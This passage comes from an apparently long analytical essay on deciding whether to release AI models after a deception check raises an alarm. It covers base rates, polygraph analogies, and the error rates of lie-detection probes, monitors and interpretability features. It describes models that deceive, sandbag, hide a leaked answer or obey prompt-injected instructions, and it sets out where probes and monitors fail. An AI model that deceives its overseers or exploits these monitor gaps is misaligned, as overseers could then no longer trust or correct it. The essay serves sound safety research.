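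Behavioural tests face the same requirement. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a regulator who treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. A test with no harmful outputs justifies release only if it lowers those odds a hundredfold. This takes 915 harmless outputs if an unsafe model misbehaves on 1% of prompts and an acceptable model on 0.5%. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097.

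### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Governments faced the same arithmetic when they used lie detectors to look for spies. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed polygraph screening of staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories, and included a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. The council compared two settings of the same test:

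| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

Dismissing everyone who failed at the first setting would mean dismissing about 200 loyal employees for each spy dismissed. By the cost rule, this makes sense only if leaving a spy in place is at least 200 times as bad as dismissing a loyal employee. At the second setting the ratio would be about 20, but eight of the ten spies would keep their jobs.

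The council assumed an accuracy of 0.90 at both settings, which was better than it expected from real polygraphs. This figure is the AUROC, which measures how well a test ranks guilty people above innocent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how the test will perform at the threshold a decision maker chooses. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a commercial example with two predictive models that score 0.7695 and 0.7471. In an illustrative month with a million cases, 1% of them positive, a team has time to review only 5,000. The lower-scoring model catches 603 positives and the higher-scoring one catches 562. If each false alarm costs $10 and each miss costs $100, the lower-scoring model's errors cost about $4,500 less.

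The number of false alarms a polygraph produces per spy caught depends more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy. According to an appendix published by the National Academies, a test with an accuracy of 0.70 produces about six times as many false alarms per spy caught as one with 0.90. Moving from a group in which half are guilty to one in which 1 in 1,000 are guilty multiplies the false alarms per spy caught by about 1,000. The National Research Council calculated that with an accuracy of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 50%, a failed test means an 81% chance of guilt in the first group but only 0.4% in the second. A detector can therefore work well on suspects and still be useless for screening. An internal check that performs well on a test set in which half the models are flawed can likewise be useless for screening releases if flawed models are rare.

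The council also found that both errors did harm beyond the individual case. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years, and badly damaged morale. The council worried about officials who believed a pass cleared a person of suspicion. At the second setting, a pass lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%, which is too little to justify relaxing other precautions.

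*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* advised agencies that if they used polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests when they have a more accurate follow-up test, but agencies had no such test to follow the polygraph. AI developers can follow up an alarm more easily because they can run a model thousands of times and vary its inputs, and they screen few enough models to investigate every alarm. A missed flaw is also more serious for them, because every copy of the model shares it.

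### Why nobody knows the base rate for hidden misalignment

There is much less evidence about how common hidden misalignment is than the National Research Council had for its rough estimate of how common spies are. The council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and thought the true rate was almost certainly far below 1% even if many had escaped notice.

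Developers have released too few frontier models to measure a low rate of flawed models. Even if a company had released 30 and could prove that all of them were sound, the 95% upper bound on its base rate would still be about 10%. It can't prove this, because hidden flaws go uncounted. Even a well-measured rate for past models might not hold for the next one, which may have new training methods and greater abilities.

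Model organisms don't show how common flawed models are. If researchers build 50 flawed models and compare them with 50 sound ones, half the models are flawed because the researchers chose that proportion. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) makes the general point that separate samples of good and bad models can show how often a test errs on each kind, but not how common each kind is.

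The answer also depends on what counts as a serious flaw. A tendency to exploit badly written tests is probably far more common than a plan to escape human control. Even for harms that appear openly in a model's output, such as help with biological weapons, Kaur describes the base rates as contested and largely unmeasured. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. That figure is sometimes quoted in these discussions, but it concerns the technology as a whole and doesn't give the chance that a particular model is misaligned.

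A developer can still make a decision without a single agreed number. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, which discusses AI systems that judge people, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) suggest that where evidence supports only a range of values, regulators should ask whether the proposed action is justified across all of it. Suppose experts' estimates of the base rate run from 0.1% to 10%, and the check has the likelihood ratio of 95 used above. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm justifies a block at any base rate above about 1 in 4,750, which is lower than every expert's estimate. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, the rate must be above about 1 in 480, and the lowest estimates are below that. The developer would then need better evidence or a response that does less harm if the alarm is false.

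### Cheaper responses and the value of more evidence

A developer can often pause to find out more before deciding whether to block or release a model. The pause is worthwhile if the new information is likely to prevent a mistake that would be worse than the delay.

Assume that a wrong block costs 100 units, a wrong release 500, and a short hold for further tests 5. Assume also that 0.1% of models have the flaw, and that an alarm has raised the chance that this model has it to 8.7%. Releasing now has an expected cost of about 43 units, and blocking now about 91. If the further tests were always right, holding would cost 5. More realistic tests might catch 80% of flaws and wrongly flag 10% of sound models. Holding would then cost about 23, including the expected cost of the tests' mistakes, which is about half the cost of releasing now.

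With these realistic tests, a hold has the lowest expected loss of the three options whenever the chance of a flaw is between about 4% and 45%. The developer therefore needs much less evidence to justify a hold than to choose a block over a release, which would take a 17% chance of a flaw. Above 45%, blocking immediately is better than holding, because the tests are too likely to clear a flawed model.

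*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) reports that relying on benchmark results alone to decide whether a material's band gap, an electronic property, met a requirement gave the wrong decision for about 20% of candidates. Deciding only the clear cases and measuring the rest cut this to 0.13%. Measuring was worthwhile as long as one measurement cost less than about 21% of what a wrong decision cost. In a second dataset, on toxicity, the limit was only about 1.2%, because the extra measurements prevented far fewer mistakes.

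All of this assumes that the new tests don't repeat the first check's mistakes. Pollanen calculated the effect of tests tending to fail on the same models. In his example, flawed candidates outnumber good ones by 100 to 1, and each test misses 30% of the flawed candidates and rejects 5% of the good ones. A candidate must pass 8 independent tests to have a 99% chance of being good. It must pass 74 if the tests' underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3, and 5,182 if the correlation is 0.5. A second probe trained on the same data may therefore add little evidence to an alarm, while finding the forbidden line in the model's code could show conclusively that the alarm was correct.

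A limited release is another option that loses less than a full block. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to offer Astra broadly but at first restrict its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Suppose such a limit loses 20 units if the model is sound and reduces the harm from a flawed one by 80%. It then has a lower expected loss than a full release once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 5%.

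Limits on customers give less protection against a model that does damage inside the company. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or the training of later models. A hold that covers only outside customers would leave this risk in place.

### For and against a precautionary threshold

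A precautionary threshold is set well below the level ordinary cost estimates would suggest, so that a developer acts on a small chance of serious harm. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it slowed the release of Astra without waiting for proof of danger. It said it "could not rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The concern was the model's capability, which is easier to test than a hidden motive.

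The main argument for precaution is that some harm can't be reversed. A company can recover from a month's delay, but no later profit makes up for a catastrophe, and most of the people harmed would have had no say in the release. Small risks also add up. If a developer made 20 releases, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flawed release would be about a third. With a 17% chance each time, it would be about 97%. The evidence may also get worse. Anthropic has told investors that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are as they get better at hiding their objectives.

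The main objection is that a large enough imagined harm can justify blocking any model. As *C_FN* grows, the threshold approaches zero, and eventually the developer should block every model, whatever the check finds. False alarms can also reduce safety, by letting a less careful rival take the market or by leading developers to stop running a check that keeps blocking their products. The National Research Council made a similar point about polygraphs, which could harm national security by driving out the people who protect it.

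Very strict rules can also be wasteful. In Pollanen's example with a correlation of 0.5, requiring a candidate to pass all 5,182 tests makes a pass trustworthy but rejects more than nine in ten good candidates.

These objections are much weaker against a short hold than against a block. A week's pause does little harm if the alarm is false, and it gives the developer time to replace a guess about the base rate with evidence about the specific model. For a block that rests on the check alone, a 2% threshold is hard to defend unless people have some reason to believe the base rate behind it, because the decision would otherwise depend mostly on a number nobody has measured.

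The National Research Council would probably have been wary of even this much calculation. It advised against using formal cost-benefit analysis to set polygraph policy, because there was no scientific basis for measuring morale, civil liberties and the chance of catching a spy on one scale. The same is true of lost sales and the risk of a catastrophe. But a developer that releases a model after an alarm has still compared them, even if it never wrote down a ratio. Stating the ratio in advance lets other people challenge it, and makes it harder for the developer to change once it knows which models the ratio would block.

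## How to measure how often a check is wrong

A developer can compare the harm from false alarms and misses only if it knows how often a check produces each. Researchers measure this by running the check on cases whose correct answer they already know and counting the mistakes. This is very hard for hidden flaws in AI models because nobody has a collection of advanced models known to deceive their developers, or of models known not to, so researchers use substitutes. They also usually count mistakes on single responses, whereas a release decision is about a whole model.

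### Where known cases come from

The easiest way to make a model lie is to instruct it to. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which answered "New York City" when a prompt told it to lie about the capital of France. The label "lie" is almost certainly correct for such answers, but a probe trained on them may learn to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

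Researchers can also give the model a role and a reason to lie. In one widely used test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The test is more realistic because nobody tells the model to lie, but the model may treat the exchange as fiction.

Model organisms don't need an instruction or story in the prompt. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to act on a hidden belief that its user is a woman. The model used feminine word forms when translating a user's sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. But training can also produce a reflex with no belief behind it. The researchers surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they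 said. One family had been trained to underperform on purpose, and its creators had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Real incidents, such as Mythos Preview's concealment of a leaked answer, are the most realistic test cases, but there are few of them, and people often disagree about the model's motive. The known incidents are also only those where the model left enough evidence for someone to notice, so a check could catch all of them and still miss better-hidden ones.

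Researchers also can't be certain that a model is sound. If a check flags a model that everyone considers sound, they will count that as a false alarm, but the check may have found a problem that everyone else missed.

### The argument that nobody can yet test a deception detector

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that these problems are the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To label a response as strategic deception, researchers need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. The paper identifies three ways they can get this wrong.

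The first mistake is to treat a habit as a strategy. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining when its owner obviously doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned a habit too. Researchers can test for this by changing what the audience seems to believe and checking whether the model adapts, but few data sets include such tests.

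Role play causes a different kind of error. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been acting out a scene, with no intent to deceive anyone.

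A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and his co-authors told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believes this, "I am Qwen" is a mistake, not a lie. A data set that labels the statement a lie will then mark a good detector wrong for not flagging it.

The paper considers several ways around these problems. One is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which works when the model writes down its plan. When a model deceives without writing down its plan, however, this method labels it as honest, and detecting that kind of deception is the main reason to look inside a model. A third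 is to train a belief into a model, but researchers then have to check that the model holds it. Studying models that act in realistic settings also helps, because their actions can contradict their words, but there are usually several possible explanations for what a model did.

The remaining option is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that they might, but argue that nobody can currently show it and that a developer needs this evidence before taking a costly step such as pausing deployment.

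I think this argument is convincing against a veto and much weaker against less demanding uses.

 

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they can serve as one auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that merely correlates with bad behaviour can satisfy the weak hope, which is enough to prompt an investigation. Blocking a release requires a detector that satisfies the strong hope, and the detectors Cooney and colleagues tested fell well short of it.

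### What the 1% false-positive rate was measured on

The best-known figures for a deception probe come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which Chughtai co-wrote before the critique above. The team trained a linear probe on activations recorded while a model completed simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on other situations, including the insider-trading scenario and deliberate underperformance. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

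That 1% false-positive rate came from ordinary chat data that had nothing to do with deception. A developer can't infer from it how often the probe flags an honest trading bot that is discussing inside information with its boss. Pre-release audits contain many such conversations, so the rate in an audit could be much higher.

The threshold was also a problem. The probe scores each token and flags a response if its average score exceeds the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the chats. Although 1% of tokens exceed that threshold, the share of responses that exceed it can be different. When they set the threshold using whole responses, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses, down from at least 96%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged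 more than 1% of ordinary chats.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the original figures in a policy argument for giving outside evaluators access to models' internals. It mentions the 1% rate but not the kind of data it came from.

The AUROC can't settle the matter, because it measures only ranking. Consider two invented detectors:

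- Detector A gives 2% of honest responses higher scores than any lie, and ranks everything else perfectly.
- Detector B gives 2% of lies lower scores than any honest response, and ranks everything else perfectly.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response 98% of the time. But at a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses, detector A catches no lies and detector B catches 98% of them.

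A good AUROC can come from data that is easier to classify than what a check would see in real use. For example, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reused four of the Goldowsky-Dill data sets, had GPT-4o label the responses, and dropped the ambiguous ones, which a developer checking a new model can't do.

### Error rates on unfamiliar data

A probe's error rates can change drastically when the test data differ from its training data. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to examine this, including prompted and trained lies and varying the reason for lying and the subject of the lie. Cooney and colleagues report that linear probes and a method based on unrelated follow-up questions both performed near chance in many of its settings. Some of those failures may be labelling errors. In an early version of one data set, which the creators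 have since revised, Gemma 3 gave a wrong answer to a question about viruses but then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan, so it wasn't deceiving them.

Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by using 13 model organisms whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so chance is 0.5. For a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the organisms. Its AUROC on the organisms was still 0.75, so its scores partly separated lies from honest responses, but with a threshold set on ordinary chats the probe did barely better than chance.

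Their own probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. If its false-positive rate was 1%, it caught only about 31% of the lies. The probe did well when a prompt produced the same gender-hiding behaviour, which suggests that training the behaviour into the model made the lies harder to detect.

A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the belief. Tests on verified lies generally have this problem, because researchers can verify a lie only if some other method already exposes it. The tests therefore leave out the lies that are hardest to detect, and the sensitivity they measure is probably too high.

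Unfamiliar data can also cause false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained and tested probes on the same kind of conversation. The AUROC exceeded 0.98, and for models with more than a billion parameters the false-positive rate stayed below 3% when the probe caught 90% of lies. When the probes were trained on MASK instead, the false-positive rate for Qwen models exceeded 30% at the same sensitivity. At high sensitivity, a probe trained on text by other models flagged more than half of the truthful responses that a small Llama model had written itself.

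Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, mentioned earlier, show the same thing for a task with much better labels, which is to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on one group of data sets and measured its errors on others:

| Test data | Error counted | Simple linear probe | Redesigned probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% |
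| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks in very long inputs | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so it misses a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The redesigned probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This fixed the problem with long inputs but did little to help detect disguised attacks. Both probes also flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary requests, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary chat would be far too low for security questions.

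A probe can fail on new data because it learned to detect something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this. In one test, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the true answer as a lie. Other tests made the false answer more likely in context, or had the model play a character who privately believed it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

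The researchers also collected 8,916 responses from three models, some of them playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes had trouble telling true statements from false ones when both appeared under the same character's instructions. A new linear probe, trained on answers about simple facts, including some that conflicted with instructions, passed all three tests. Better training data can evidently remove known shortcuts, but a developer can test only for the shortcuts it has thought of.

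### Attacked agents that behave safely

The choice of sound cases can matter as much as the choice of flawed ones. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) studied whether a monitor could detect from an AI agent's activations that the agent was about to obey instructions an attacker had hidden in emails, calendars and files. In one case, a user asked for the time of a yoga class, and the calendar contained a hidden instruction to send an email first. The labels were clear because the agent either called the forbidden tool or didn't.

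In the main test of 280 cases, the agent, a small Qwen model, obeyed the attacker in 141, ignored the attack in 99, and faced no attack in 40. A score based on keywords in NLA text had an AUROC of 0.543, close to chance. A classifier trained on the same text reached 0.950, so the text contained useful information that the keyword score missed.

But most of that information was about the attack, not the agent's response to it. When Sinha looked only at attacked agents in the steps before they acted, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.556. A probe trained on the activations flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the agent acted, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 runs with no attack. Its false-positive rate was therefore 100% if a tester used the ignored attacks as the sound cases, and 45% if they used the runs with no attack.

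Sinha then trained new probes only on attacked agents, so they had to distinguish those that obeyed from those that didn't. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.853, but a simple classifier that read the visible text did equally well, at 0.855. The NLA text remained near chance, although combining three samples of it helped somewhat. These results come from small models and a single benchmark, and a larger model's NLA might do better. In other tests too, the sound cases should include models that face the same temptation as the flawed ones and resist it.

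### Detecting lies that the text can't reveal

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results so far. The researchers assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens. In one experiment, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal. One had that goal and was lying, while the other had a different goal and was telling the truth. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, so the remaining text did not reveal which one was lying. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

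This is strong evidence that the probe detects something beyond the wording of a response. It also overturns an earlier negative result, since the team tested the probe in the same setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. Error rates evidently differ between probes and can improve quickly. Even so, if only 1% of denials were lies, about three in four of this probe's alarms would be false.

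The same team tested agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The probes had to distinguish the steps these agents took after starting the side task from harmless steps, which came from the same agents before they started it and from agents with no secret instructions. A probe that only detected the instructions would have wrongly flagged the first agents' earlier steps. The best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In a second set of long tasks, however, the team had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false positives, and a developer looking for an unknown flaw may not know what to ask.

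The training data are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning. The team estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Label errors limit how low a false-positive rate anyone can demonstrate. If 0.74% of the responses labelled honest were really lies, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.74%.

### From responses to models

All of these error rates describe individual responses, requests or steps. To judge a whole model, a developer needs a rule that combines many readings into one result. Suppose the developer runs 500 conversations with each model and raises an alarm if the check flags at least 12. If every conversation with a sound model has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a sound model will trigger the alarm only about 0.5% of the time. But the flag rate can differ between sound models. One with an unusual writing style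 might have 3% of its conversations flagged, and it would trigger the alarm about 80% of the time.

Running more conversations with the same model doesn't show how much models differ from one another. Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size. For *k* models with *m* responses each, it is

*km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* measures how similar the check's errors are within a model. With 20 models, 1,000 responses each and an assumed *ρ* of 0.05, the 20,000 responses are worth about 393 independent ones. However many responses the developer adds, the number can't exceed 400.

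The most direct solution is to count models. If a check's true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* sound models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After 20 sound models without a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 14%. The table shows what an alarm would then mean if the rate were at its upper limit, 1% of models had the flaw and the check caught 95% of them:

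| Sound models tested, no false alarms | Upper limit on false-positive rate | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 49% |

To show with 95% confidence that a check's false alarm rate is below 1%, a developer needs to test it on 299 sound models without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, the developer needs 473. No company has that many independently trained frontier models. It could cheaply make hundreds of variants of one model, but they would share most of their internal structure, and a check that works on all of them might still fail on the next model. This calculation assumes that the next model resembles the ones tested.

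Sensitivity has the same problem. If a check caught all 13 of Cooney and colleagues' organisms, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 79%. The organisms cover only seven types of behaviour and are built on two closely related models. Counting each type once lowers that figure to 65%.

### Running many checks

Developers usually run more than one check. Twenty independent checks, each with a 1% false-positive rate, have an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a sound model. That chance is lower if the checks tend to make the same mistakes, but the developer has to measure how often they do. Testing several snapshots, layers or phrasings of a question also makes a false alarm more likely.

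There are good reasons to use several probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explored separate probes for different types of deception, such as evasion and forgery. The benefit of specialising was uneven, since the probe built for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. But using more probes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 16 probes each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 15%.

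A developer could keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% by limiting each of 20 checks to 0.05%, but demonstrating a rate that low would take 5,990 sound models without a false alarm. It is much easier to treat the 20 checks as a single test that raises an alarm whenever any of them does. Demonstrating a combined rate of 1% again takes 299 sound models without a false alarm.

The developer must also fix the checks and thresholds before this measurement. If it adjusts a threshold until 20 sound models pass, their passing is little evidence that a twenty-first would. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe and chose among them using separate validation data. The version that scored best on the final test often did much better than the one they had chosen, so choosing by test score would have made the probes look more accurate than they were.

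## How to show that a feature means what its label says

A check can have low error rates and still detect the wrong thing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team were training detectors for harmful requests, with harmful examples from one public collection and harmless ones from another. One of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team noticed and fixed the data. Otherwise, a detector built on that feature would have scored well on any test set from the same two collections but missed harmful requests phrased as questions.

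A larger test set of the same kind doesn't reveal that a feature is mislabeled. To find out, researchers can control the prompts, compare the feature's score with that of a meaningless feature, change the feature inside the model, or check whether another method produces the same finding.

### Matched control prompts

The simplest precaution is to compare prompts that differ only in the property of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt presented a task as a user's request and the other presented it as a test.

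Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed what can happen without such matching. The first probe learned from the usual comparison, which is benchmark questions against ordinary chat messages. Devbunova then had another model rewrite chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A second probe learned from data in which both tests and real requests came in both formats. The table shows how often each probe, reading a small Llama model, classified a prompt as a test:

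| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary chat requests | 0% | 0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise exam format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. Balanced training largely fixed the problem, but the conversational test items all came from one collection of dialogues, so the second probe may partly have learned that collection's style. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test, although safety tests are where a developer most needs to detect a model's awareness of being tested.

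Even when prompts are well matched, the direction a probe finds can depend on their wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of presenting ordinary use, then put identical tasks in all 36 combinations. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0.37 for directions built from different wordings. Across four Qwen models, test awareness appeared to increase with model size under one wording (a correlation of +0.94) and decrease under another (−0.82).

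Only 0.8% of the variation in Noël's scores came from differences between the models. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, a comparison using one wording scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These were small models, but any developer that uses a single wording to compare a new model with its predecessor could have the same problem.

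If a probe still works on matched prompts, the differences the researchers controlled can't explain its score, but a difference nobody thought of still could.

### Random directions and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

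*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with a version of BERT, a language network, that had random weights and so had learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations could still predict to some extent whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The paper also collects earlier cases in which SAEs, methods for tracing circuits and other tools produced plausible explanations of random networks.

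A random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a probe can detect a word like "terrible" from them. The probe's success doesn't show what the network learned in training. Similarly, if a deception probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on a trained model and 0.85 on an untrained copy, most of its advantage over chance would come from the wording of the conversations.

Researchers can test whether a feature means what its label says by repeating the whole analysis on meaningless alternatives, such as networks with random weights or data with shuffled labels. Twenty random versions can be enough, because the probability that the real result would beat all 20 by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Noël applied a similar control to published evaluation-awareness probes and found that a direction with no information about evaluation recovered a substantial part of each score.

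SAE features need the same comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. They then trained SAEs on real activations while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. The best of these scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on how well labels predicted feature activity (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

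The baselines differed in how random they were. The one that did best at editing could still learn a lot, because training could move each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. So training improves the features, but a readable label and a good benchmark score are weak evidence that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues use these results to criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not to reject the method.

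*The Dead Salmons* points out that many of the improvements in methods so far, including random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers could apply routinely. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will solve the problem. The paper agrees in part with another objection, that a tool's usefulness matters more than whether its explanation is true. That objection is reasonable if people can measure usefulness, but the paper notes that a practical benchmark without a random baseline can mislead too.

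Beating a random baseline shows that a signal depends on something specific to the trained model. Researchers still have to find out what that is and whether the model uses it.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers can also test a feature's label by steering the model with the feature or removing it (ablation). If the label is correct, the model's behaviour should change in a way the label predicts.

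Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited texts into activations, subtracted one from the other, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break.

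The edit succeeded about half the time. In one case the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", but some other attempts produced odd or broken lines. A strong enough edit stopped the model from using "rabbit" at all. This is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but the NLA may have captured only part of the plan. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or get distorted in the reconstruction. Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme when they replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

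A direction made from text full of the word "mouse" might work simply by making the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had a larger effect than a random vector did.

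This is stronger evidence because the edit changed what the text said about the reward and left the choice of number to the model. However, the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Causal tests can understate or overstate a feature's importance. *The Dead Salmons* describes networks with several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Removing a feature the model uses may then change nothing, because another pathway takes over. Changing a feature can also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which makes the feature look more important than it is. The editing scores that Korznikov and colleagues got from nearly random directions show why a steering experiment also needs a random control.

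Even a clear effect on a model's behavior doesn't confirm a feature's label. If adding a "deception" direction makes a model lie more, the direction may represent deception or playing a villain. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is ambiguous in the same way, because it responds most strongly to the words of dubious characters.

### Agreement between independent methods

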